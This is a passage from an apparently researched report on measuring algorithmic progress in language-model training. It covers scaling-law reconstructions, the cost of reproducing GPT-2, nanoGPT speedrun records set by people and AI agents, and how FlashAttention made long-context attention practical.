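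A gain this small is hard to reconcile with the translation results. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Still, one of the study's authors, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, calls the objection potentially devastating. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does not settle the matter. It again estimates a very wide range of rates, and its data are too sparse to test whether gains depend on scale.

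### Testing one component at a time

Experiments avoid this bias because the experimenter decides how much compute each algorithm gets. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for older or alternative versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input, gave a gain of 1.17, and a better way to encode the order of the tokens gave a gain of 1.44. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made less than a 5% difference. The largest gain, 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network at an earlier point in each layer. Replacing an older method for updating the parameters with AdamW, a common one, gave a gain of 1.67.

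The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the individual gains, including the step from an LSTM to an early transformer, and got a factor of 21.7. When they compared a modern transformer directly with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9. For the post-2017 components alone, the expected gain was a factor of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

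The same caution applies to estimating the combined gain from discoveries made by AI. Ten 10% improvements would multiply to a 2.6-fold gain if they were independent, but the gain from using all ten together could be much smaller.

Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The total came to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

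### Gains that grow with scale

The missing factor could come from innovations whose compute-equivalent gain $f(C)$ grows with compute instead of staying constant. In an invented example, the reducible loss is $C^{-0.05}$ under the old method and $C^{-0.06}$ under the new one, with compute measured in arbitrary units. If the new method needs compute $C'$ to match the old one, then

$$C'^{-0.06} = C^{-0.05}, \qquad C' = C^{5/6}, \qquad f(C) = \frac{C}{C'} = C^{1/6}$$

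The gain is 10 at a million units of compute and 100 at a trillion, with no new discovery in between. If compute grew fourfold a year, the gain would rise by 26% a year, and an observer could easily mistake this rise for a stream of new algorithms.

To look for such an effect, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and transformers with up to about 29 million on the same web text. Reducible loss fell with training compute with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the modern transformers. The transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Both losses are poor, equivalent to a typical probability of about 0.5% and 1.2% for the right token. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 training budgets gives a gap of about 77-fold.

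A "retro" transformer with four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer. The improvements since 2017 therefore seem to give about the same gain at every scale tested. Changing the optimizer also made little difference to the slope. Earlier evidence on architectures is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies that found little change in exponents, and one on speech that found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs.

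Sanderson and colleagues looked for changes to the transformer whose gains depend on scale. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding one change at a time. Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens, had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.52 in the small model, meaning it roughly doubled the compute needed for the same performance. In the larger model the gain was 0.96, where 1 means no change. The gain from multi-query attention, a memory-saving variant, rose from 0.67 in the small model to 0.93 in the larger one.

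They interpret this as the start of a trend, but two sizes are too few to establish one, and neither variant beat the baseline on this measure. The published losses also don't fit the gains. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should have given it a gain above 1. Sanderson and colleagues also class some changes as equally useful at every scale, but three of these together gave a gain of 3.5 in the small model and only 1.8 in the larger one.

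### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

Another scale-dependent improvement came from rebalancing model size and training data, without changing the network. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after a model they trained. With 100 times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 29 times larger and the training text 3.5 times longer, while Chinchilla scaling makes both ten times larger.

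Later studies traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of the models it was based on. The original analysis did not count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and can make up much of a small model. It also gave every run the same length of warm-up, the initial phase of training with smaller steps.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla law is correct and calculate how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2-fold from switching to Chinchilla at $10^{20}$ FLOP, where the two rules nearly agree. The gain rises to 3.7-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a 2023 budget, and to about 7-fold at $10^{23}$ FLOP. Ho and colleagues similarly estimate a two- to fourfold gain for large models. The actual historical gain is less certain, because it is often unclear which rule developers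 followed.

### Reconstructing the total

By extending the fitted curves to the 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues get a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360. It has three parts:

| Change | Gain in 2023 | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and other scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

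The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the difference.

Even the 12% in the last row may be partly scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP, both well above the factor of 2 in the reconstruction.

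For small models trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of only about 20-fold, less than a decade of Moore's law would give. Companies with large budgets therefore got far more out of the same published ideas than small laboratories did.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A chart could therefore show rapid algorithmic progress since 2012 even if nobody had found anything new for years.

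Whether the transformer counts as a compute-efficiency gain or a capability-ceiling gain also depends on the compute budget. With Chinchilla scaling, its advantage at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP is about 1,300-fold, so an LSTM would need about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match it. That is close to the $10^{25}$ FLOP that Ho and colleagues took as the budget of a leading model in 2024, so the LSTM could in principle catch up. But if the curves continue to a transformer trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, the advantage grows to roughly 12,000-fold, and the LSTM would need about $10^{29}$ FLOP, which is out of reach. This second calculation extrapolates even further and is very rough, but it shows how an efficiency gain can become a higher capability ceiling as budgets grow.

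### What changes on fixed hardware

A self-improvement loop on fixed hardware could not scale up its compute to get these growing gains. In the invented example, a company that stays at a million units of compute keeps its gain of 10 and would need a million times as much compute to reach 100. Better utilization would help little, since even 2.5 times as many operations would raise the gain only to about 12.

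Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute budgets grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers, so it would have been even slower without another change of that size.

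This could make estimates of $r$, the returns to research, too high, because some of the efficiency gains they attribute to research may have come from larger training runs. Epoch AI's newsletter raises this problem but also argues that software may now improve about tenfold a year. Some estimates of $r$ assume a threefold rate, so the faster rate would raise them. The newsletter concludes that an accelerating software loop is less likely than its author had thought, though still possible.

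A loop could also discover a new architecture with a steeper curve and get a large gain immediately. If nobody had found the transformer until 2023, switching to it then would have given a gain of several hundredfold on the same chips. Forethought therefore thinks scale-dependence could count for or against a software intelligence explosion. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than it seemed, but much larger future computers may make algorithms worthwhile that would have been useless before.

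Small experiments could easily miss such an algorithm. Suppose the new method in the invented example also has an overhead that makes it need 20 times as much compute. Its gain is then $C^{1/6}/20$, which is 0.5 at a million units and 5 at a trillion. An AI researcher who tested ideas only at a million units would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues warn about this problem, which is one reason the supply of compute for experiments matters in the debate over bottlenecks. But Forethought points out that at today's large scales, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that nobody could overlook it.

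### How far the evidence reaches

The main weakness of the reconstruction is the small size of its experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran the final ones in three days on eight older chips. They had to extrapolate their LSTM curve over about five orders of magnitude to reach the compute budgets of 2023, which magnifies small errors in its slope. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured losses at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case, so their large share is better supported than the estimate of 3,360.

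The slope of the LSTM curve is especially uncertain because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may have a larger advantage on longer texts. The experiments also used small models, and Kaplan's rule, which was derived from small models too, was a poor guide for large ones.

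Gundlach and colleagues' analysis mostly leaves out data and post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant). They tested no datasets and excluded data from the 3,360 figure. Patel and Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a small-scale test in which better data seemed to matter more than better models. Epoch AI's newsletter adds that AI capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need scale.

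## The falling cost of training GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 Google TPU v3 chips for a week. At $8 per chip-hour, the cloud price at the time, the run cost about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, matched GPT-2's performance for about $73 with nanochat, his small open-source program for training chatbots. His run took three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says the cost fell about 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

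The "level" here is a score called CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scored 0.2565, and the nanochat model scored slightly higher. Karpathy did not match GPT-2's loss.

### Splitting the 600-fold fall

Karpathy's write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, credits better chips, software, algorithms and data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses how much each contributed:

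| Source of the gain | Factor | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | More operations per dollar |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | Compute efficiency |
| Optimization for particular hardware | 2.5 | Throughput |
| Better training data | 8 | Compute efficiency |

The factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes offers them only as a plausible story and did not check them in detail. The hardware factor has the firmest basis. It comes from Epoch AI's estimate that operations per dollar have grown by 30% a year, which compounds to about a sixfold increase over seven years.

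If the split is roughly right, better learning contributed a factor of 40, or 58% of the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale. Hardware contributed 28% and throughput gains 14%. A self-improvement loop on fixed hardware would not get the factor of 6 from better hardware, which leaves a 100-fold gain.

The data factor depends heavily on the target. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. Such pages probably help more with tests of knowledge than with predicting ordinary web text, so the factor might have been smaller if Karpathy had matched GPT-2's loss.

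In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looks at Karpathy's earlier 2024 reproduction of GPT-2. It needed fewer than 30 billion tokens to match the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark, against perhaps 100 billion for the original in 2019. But OpenAI had probably trained on a smaller collection of text about ten times over, which is inefficient. Gundlach suspects that better text alone gave only a two- to fourfold gain, so part of Byrnes's factor of 8 may reflect better use of data.

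The same reproduction, which cost $672, gives a rough check on the throughput factor. Gundlach starts from a 2019 cost of $50,000, divides by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations, and gets about $1,700. That is about 2.5 times the reproduction's cost (he gives 2.25), and he attributes the difference to higher utilization and similar gains.

That agreement with Byrnes may be partly luck. Gundlach warns that some of his inputs could be off by a factor of four. His hardware comparison also uses an advertised H100 speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, which applies to 8-bit numbers or to matrices with many zeros. The ordinary 16-bit rate is about half as fast. At that rate, hardware would contribute a factor of 5.5 and the unexplained gap would grow to 4.5.

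Published figures for utilization suggest a smaller gain, less than twofold. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to an earlier version of Byrnes's post, lists 30% for a 2019 system on a single chip and 38–55% for large training runs since 2022.

### A 700-fold fall on fixed hardware

Cunningham and colleagues write that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is the reduction on the same hardware, so it does not confirm Karpathy's 600-fold fall in cost, which includes better hardware. Dividing out Byrnes's factor of 6 for hardware would reduce Karpathy's figure to about 100.

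The 700-fold figure appears to come from Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors. METR (2026) reports his estimate as 707 and notes that it includes throughput gains, such as those from FlashAttention and a 16-bit number format. FLOP efficiency improved by only about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, or 27 to 41 times over seven years. Throughput gains would therefore account for the remaining factor of roughly 17 to 26.

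This is far above Byrnes's 2.5, mainly because the two calculations treat new chips differently. A program written in 2019 would leave much of an H100 unused, since the chip is fastest with number formats that the old program doesn't use. Rewriting the program counts as a large software gain if the calculation holds hardware fixed, but mostly as a hardware gain if it lets hardware improve over the years. Byrnes himself suggests that optimization could speed up a careless early program 20-fold on a fixed setup.

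Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a given capability. By that definition, a factor of about 30 or 40 is a more accurate estimate than 700, at least before counting better data. Most of the rest comes from throughput gains.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, makes it possible to sort individual improvements. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as they can. The target matches Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest, 124-million-parameter GPT-2. His program took 45 minutes in May 2024. METR counts 77 records by March 2026, when the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

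The starting program could already reach the target, so the contest cannot reveal capability-ceiling gains. Every record is a throughput gain, a compute-efficiency gain or a mixture. The log in the contest's repository, *modded-nanogpt*, gives the times for the first records in this table, and Byrnes and METR give the effects of the last two:

| Record | Change | Kind of gain | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
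| 2 | Better learning rate and encoding of token order | Compute efficiency | 45 to 31.4 minutes |
| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer | Compute efficiency | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes |
| 7 | Newer version of PyTorch, the software library | Throughput | About 9% faster |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a tool for restricting which tokens the model compares | Mixed | 30% faster |

Contestants also use 8-bit numbers in the model's last layer. In nanochat, switching to 8-bit numbers and a slightly deeper model cut training time by 4%, from 3.04 to 2.91 hours.

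Muon, an optimizer, was the contest's most influential invention. An optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. Ordinary optimizers tend to change a matrix of parameters a lot in a few directions and very little in the others. Muon makes the changes about equally large in all directions. If the proposed change is $M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the size of the change in each direction, Muon replaces it with approximately $UV^{\top}$.

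Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a formula that needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly. The simplest formula of this kind is

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^{\top}X$$

It keeps the directions the same and turns each size $s$ into $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A size of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, and approaches 1. (Muon uses a longer formula that gets close to 1 in fewer rounds.)

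*modded nanogpt remixed* isolates the effect of Muon by training the same tuned model with Muon and with Adam, a standard optimizer. Training takes 10 minutes 15 seconds with Adam and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a 1.7-fold speedup. Multiplying this by the 1.33- to 3.55-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for earlier changes to the transformer gives a combined gain of 2.3- to 6-fold. Byrnes's factor of 5 for learning algorithms is therefore plausible but near the top of that range.

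Most of the contest's progress came from better learning. Gundlach asked Claude and Codex, two AI systems, to estimate the number of operations behind each record. By their estimates, the number of operations fell almost as fast as the training time, so everything else contributed only a factor of 1.1 to the speedup. A copy of the contest's description on Trendshift gives a similar result for an earlier period. When the record reached 3 minutes, training was 15 times as fast as at the start and used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, about 14 times fewer.

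One reason is that Karpathy's starting program already had FlashAttention and other speedups, so contestants had less room to improve throughput. The factor of 1.1 is also a net figure. The PyTorch upgrade alone gave almost that much, so the other speedups may only have offset new methods that ran less efficiently on the chips.

The ideas were often modest. METR rates a change as shallow if it involved little more than tuning or installing a library, and as moderate if it took some expertise to adapt a known idea. These two groups account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. Contestants imported or adapted the ideas behind nearly all of the first 20 records from existing work, but they invented the ideas behind a third of the later ones.

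METR (2026) later estimated that each 1% improvement since early 2025 took contestants roughly 16 hours of work. This figure stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the growth equation, that would mean a $\beta$ near 0, with improvements getting no harder to find, but METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimate also excludes the work behind borrowed ideas, and new inventions took about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as copied changes.

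Many of the gains carry over to somewhat larger models. Gundlach finds similar gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they are slightly larger in the smaller model, and many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun. But Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, expects that some of the tricks won't work at larger scales. The optimizer Muon has been used at the largest scale, in the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. This doesn't show how much compute Muon saves in those models, and the gains from new optimizers can shrink with scale.

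### What AI agents have found

In 2025 researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh built a test for AI agents from the contest, the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark. Each of its 19 tasks gives an agent the program that set one record and asks it to reproduce the next improvement. Some versions add hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. The four models they tested, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints.

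Those models are now old, and newer agents have also contributed to records. METR lists four such contributions from late 2025 and early 2026. Locus and Aster increased throughput, Locus by combining several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel and Aster by improving how a kernel accessed memory. Station improved learning with a higher minimum learning rate and shorter texts early in training. Hiverge improved both throughput and learning by changing how the chips share work and the connections inside the network.

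Station also found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled program ignored one of its settings. METR rates all four records as shallow or moderate, but it rates many recent human records the same way. Each of the four also credits a human, and nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts or how much compute they took.

Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, has an agent repeatedly edit nanochat's training program, train a small model for five minutes, and keep the edit if the loss improves. Karpathy reported that in about two days the agent found around 20 useful changes, including adding a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and improving optimizer settings. The changes also helped a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time nanochat takes to reach GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Most of the changes corrected or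 tuned a known design.

A larger experiment used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes, so faster kernels don't improve the score. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Code and Codex made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The runs took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At $3 an hour, the price implied by nanochat's $73, they would have cost about $42,000, nearly as much as training the original GPT-2.

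The agents were good at combining and tuning published methods. But when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, they failed to improve on the baseline. Claude's best result relied on Contra-Muon, a human-made variant of Muon that it found only after a restart led it to fetch the latest public code. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

According to a post by Wang (2026), AI work from a company called Recursive lowered the main record by 3% in June 2026, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

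Published records leave out failures, so METR ran its own controlled test. It gave six models up to $10,000 each for AI usage and chips, and started them from the March 2026 record training time of 85.56 seconds. It then reran their claimed improvements more than 40 times. The speedups claimed by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise. GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster.

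METR compares these gains with human labour at about $2,500 per 1%. At that rate, Opus 4.8 makes at least as much progress per dollar as people until it has spent about $3,300, after which people make more. This break-even point depends heavily on the assumed cost of labour, and would be $14,400 if each 1% took $10,000 of human work. METR also thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, but expects a cheaper one would not have produced much larger speedups.

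Most of the changes were tuning. The largest accepted gain from Opus 4.8 came from shortening the training schedule from 1,450 to 1,390 steps and giving more of them to the final stage, which saved 0.6–0.8%. GPT-5.5's best-received idea was a faster way to load data, which raised throughput by about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 also saved time by freezing part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, but the maintainer did not accept this change because it was too closely fitted to the contest's target.

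The maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas, but those account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs" and thought they were less useful for other models than many human contributions, which more often change the architecture or the underlying system.

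## FlashAttention and speedups that led to new abilities

The nanoGPT speedrun has a fixed target, so a faster kernel can only save its contestants time. Other developers can use the speedup to train on longer texts or larger images, and the resulting models may do things that earlier models could not. FlashAttention, a kernel from 2022, computes the same result as older code, yet it led to the first transformers that did better than chance on a test with very long inputs. This makes it hard to draw a sharp line between throughput gains and better learning.

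### Why attention needs so much memory

In self-attention, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To score a pair of tokens, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adds up the products. An operation called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output for that token is the average of all the values, with these weights. In matrix form,

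$$S = QK^{\top}, \qquad P = \text{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV$$

For $N$ tokens with $d$ numbers in each list, $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ have $N$ rows and $d$ columns. But $S$ and $P$ have $N$ rows and $N$ columns, so their size grows with the square of the text's length. At 2 bytes per number:

| Tokens | Scores | Memory for one score matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 2 MB |
| 64,000 | 4.1 billion | 8.2 GB |

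Each layer of a transformer runs several copies of this operation in parallel, called attention heads, and each head has its own score matrix. With 12 heads, the score matrices for one layer would need 98 GB at 64,000 tokens, more than the 40 to 80 GB of main memory on an Nvidia A100 chip. The output that the model uses is much smaller, about 8 MB per head if $d$ is 64.

Moving the scores also takes time. The A100's main memory transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. The chip also has memory about ten times faster, but only 192 KB in each of its 108 processing units. Standard code writes $S$ to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes $P$, and reads that back to multiply it by $V$. At 64,000 tokens, these four transfers total 33 GB per head and take 16 to 22 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for much of that time.

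### Computing attention in blocks

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a kernel that never writes the full score matrix to main memory. The kernel loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, computes their scores with a block of queries, adds the result to the output and discards the scores.

The difficulty is the softmax, which divides each weight by a sum over the whole row, while the kernel sees only part of the row at a time. So for each row the kernel keeps the largest score so far, $m$, and the sum $\ell$ of the exponentials of all scores so far, measured relative to $m$. Two blocks combine as follows:

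$$m = \max(m_1, m_2), \qquad \ell = e^{m_1 - m}\,\ell_1 + e^{m_2 - m}\,\ell_2$$

Suppose a row has the scores 1 and 3 in one block and 2 and 5 in the next. The first block gives $m_1 = 3$ and $\ell_1 = e^{-2} + 1 = 1.135$. The second gives $m_2 = 5$ and $\ell_2 = e^{-3} + 1 = 1.050$. Combining them gives $m = 5$ and $\ell = e^{-2} \times 1.135 + 1.050 = 1.203$, which is what summing over all four scores at once would give. The kernel rescales its partial output in the same way, so the final answer is exact apart from rounding.

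Training uses the scores again when the program works backwards through the network to adjust the parameters. FlashAttention recomputes them instead of storing them. In a test on the attention step of a medium-sized GPT-2, this raised the number of operations by 13% but cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3. Because FlashAttention produces the same result with slightly more arithmetic, it counts as a throughput gain under the first of the three tests.

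FlashAttention reduces memory use more than running time. In one set of tests at 4,096 tokens, it ran 1.7 times as fast as standard code and used about a twentieth of the memory, 0.8 GB instead of 17 GB. Standard code ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens on a 40 GB chip. FlashAttention handled 65,536 tokens with 13.4 GB because its memory use grows only in proportion to length. Its running time still grew with the square of the length, from 30 milliseconds at 4,096 tokens to 7.5 seconds at 65,536.

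### Faster training and longer texts

Attention is only part of the work of training, so whole training runs gained less than the attention step:

| Model | Earlier program | With FlashAttention | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, a model for analysing text | 20.0 minutes (Nvidia) | 17.4 minutes | 1.15 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.7 days (Megatron-LM) | 2.7 days | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 11.5 days (Megatron-LM) | 6.9 days | 1.7 |

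Compared with the widely used Hugging Face program, the two GPT-2 runs were 3.5 and 3 times as fast. GPT-2 small reached the same perplexity, 18.2, with all three programs. (Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and lower is better.)

Dao and colleagues then used some of the saved time to train GPT-2 small on passages of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024. Training took 3.6 days and lowered the perplexity to 17.5, so the model was better than the Megatron-LM one and took less time to train. Longer inputs also helped a model classify legal cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Its score rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384.

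### What it took to solve Path-X

These are gradual improvements. The claim of an entirely new ability rests on Path-X, a task from *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for long inputs. The model receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels, one pixel at a time, and decides whether a dashed path connects two circles. None of the 11 models that Tay and colleagues tested beat the 50% expected from guessing, although all scored between 66% and 78% on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

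With FlashAttention, a transformer scored 61.4% on Path-X. On Path-256, a version with 65,536 pixels, exact FlashAttention failed, but a block-sparse variant scored 63.1%. The variant skips most of the comparisons between tokens, so it computes a different result and is not purely a speedup. In timing tests at that length, it ran about 149 times as fast as the exact version, which may have been too slow to train. Dao and colleagues note that Path-256 has relatively shorter paths than Path-X, which makes a high score easier.

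Lack of memory can't fully explain the earlier failures, because several of the 11 models used little memory. At about 4,000 tokens, Performer needed 1.06 GB, compared with 9.48 GB for the ordinary transformer, and it still learned nothing on Path-X. The training methods also differed. Tay and colleagues trained every model from scratch, while Dao and colleagues first trained theirs on 64-by-64-pixel images and then moved it to the larger ones. The 61.4% accuracy therefore came from a better training method as well as a better kernel.

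Training made a large difference to transformers' scores on Path-X. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) first trained transformers to predict missing pixels in the task's own training images. A transformer the size of Tay and colleagues' then scored 88%, and a larger one with a newer way of encoding positions scored 93%. Without this pretraining, the larger one still scored 85%.

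Amos and colleagues used FlashAttention by default. They also saved some computation on Path-X by splitting each image into four blocks of 4,096 pixels and letting each block attend only to itself and its neighbours. This still covers up to 10 of the 16 pairs of blocks. They list transformers as computationally infeasible for Path-256.

Another architecture had solved Path-X before FlashAttention. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) introduced S4, which replaces attention with a running state that each new token updates by a simple linear rule. The compute it needs grows almost in proportion to length, and it scored 96% on Path-X. So the ability was new for transformers but not for neural networks. FlashAttention made the long inputs practical, but most of the accuracy came from better training and, in S4's case, a different architecture.

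### Storing less about earlier tokens

Long texts also take up a lot of memory when a trained model generates text, because it produces one token at a time and stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. FlashAttention doesn't shrink this store, but other changes to attention do. In the original design, every head has its own keys and values. In multi-query attention (MQA), all heads share one set, and in grouped-query attention (GQA), each small group of heads shares one. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one compressed list of numbers per token, from which the model can derive the keys and values for every head.

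An invented model shows the size of the saving. It has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and its keys and values each contain 128 numbers of 2 bytes. Its parameters take up 14 GB of an 80 GB chip, which leaves 66 GB for stored keys and values:

| Method | Store for a 64,000-token text | Texts that fit on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 33.6 GB | 1 |
| GQA with 8 groups | 8.4 GB | 7 |
| MQA | 1.05 GB | 62 |

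In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes writes that MQA made longer texts practical in 2019 but lowered quality somewhat, and that GQA and MLA later recovered most of the loss. He believes that without such changes, the memory demands of long texts would have pushed utilization almost to zero. He thinks these methods are probably very important but does not know how to quantify their importance.

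They are also hard to classify. They change the computed result, so they fail the first test. They don't improve learning at equal FLOP either, and MQA fell short of the baseline in Sanderson and colleagues' estimates. A measure that counts only operations leaves out the saved memory, which lets a model handle longer texts or a chip serve more users. It also lowers the cost of generating text, which matters for training reasoning models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that the savings work well with FlashAttention because fewer keys and values mean less data to move.

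### AlexNet on two graphics cards

AlexNet, the 2012 image network that Hernandez and Brown used as their baseline, also depended on making a known method practical to run. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, had already written code to train convolutional networks, a standard type of image network, on Nvidia graphics cards. He had used it on CIFAR-10, a small image collection. He then extended the code to run on several cards and trained a network on ImageNet, a far larger collection, using a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

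Training AlexNet on about 1.2 million images took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 GB of memory each. A run 20 times slower would have taken about four months, and Krizhevsky could have tried three versions a year instead of 60. Besides his code, AlexNet depended on new graphics cards and better data from ImageNet. Earlier neural networks had done well on smaller image collections without changing the field.

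### Would more hardware have done the same?

A throughput gain can change what models do when a known method works in principle but takes too much time or memory at the required size. The gain makes the method practical at that size, as happened to transformers with FlashAttention and to convolutional networks with AlexNet.

More hardware could often do the same. Standard attention used 17 GB at 4,096 tokens for one layer with eight heads, processing 16 texts at once. A single Path-X image is four times as long as one of those texts, so it needs 16 times as much memory, or 17 GB. A network with four such layers would need 68 GB for attention, or two 40 GB chips. For Path-256 it would need about 1.1 terabytes, or 28 chips. Training would have been slow, but a large company could have afforded it in 2022. By the third test, FlashAttention did not raise the capability ceiling on these tasks,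 although it effectively did for a researcher with a single chip.

There may also have been other ways to save memory. Dao and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Rabe and Staats to recompute parts of attention instead of storing them, but they say existing versions gave up speed to save memory.

Waiting can also substitute for a speedup. At the pace of Moore's law, chips take between eight and nine years to become 20 times as fast. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, as it has recently, a leading company would have 20 times as much in two years. In such cases the ability would have arrived without the speedup, but years later.

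The argument is weaker for very long texts, because FlashAttention changed how fast memory use grows with text length. Its 20-fold saving at 4,096 tokens becomes about 330-fold at 65,536 tokens and 5,000-fold at a million. At a million tokens, standard attention would need more than a petabyte of memory in the same test. At some length, standard attention becomes impractical on any budget, much as the LSTM does at large scales.

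### Can such thresholds feed a loop?

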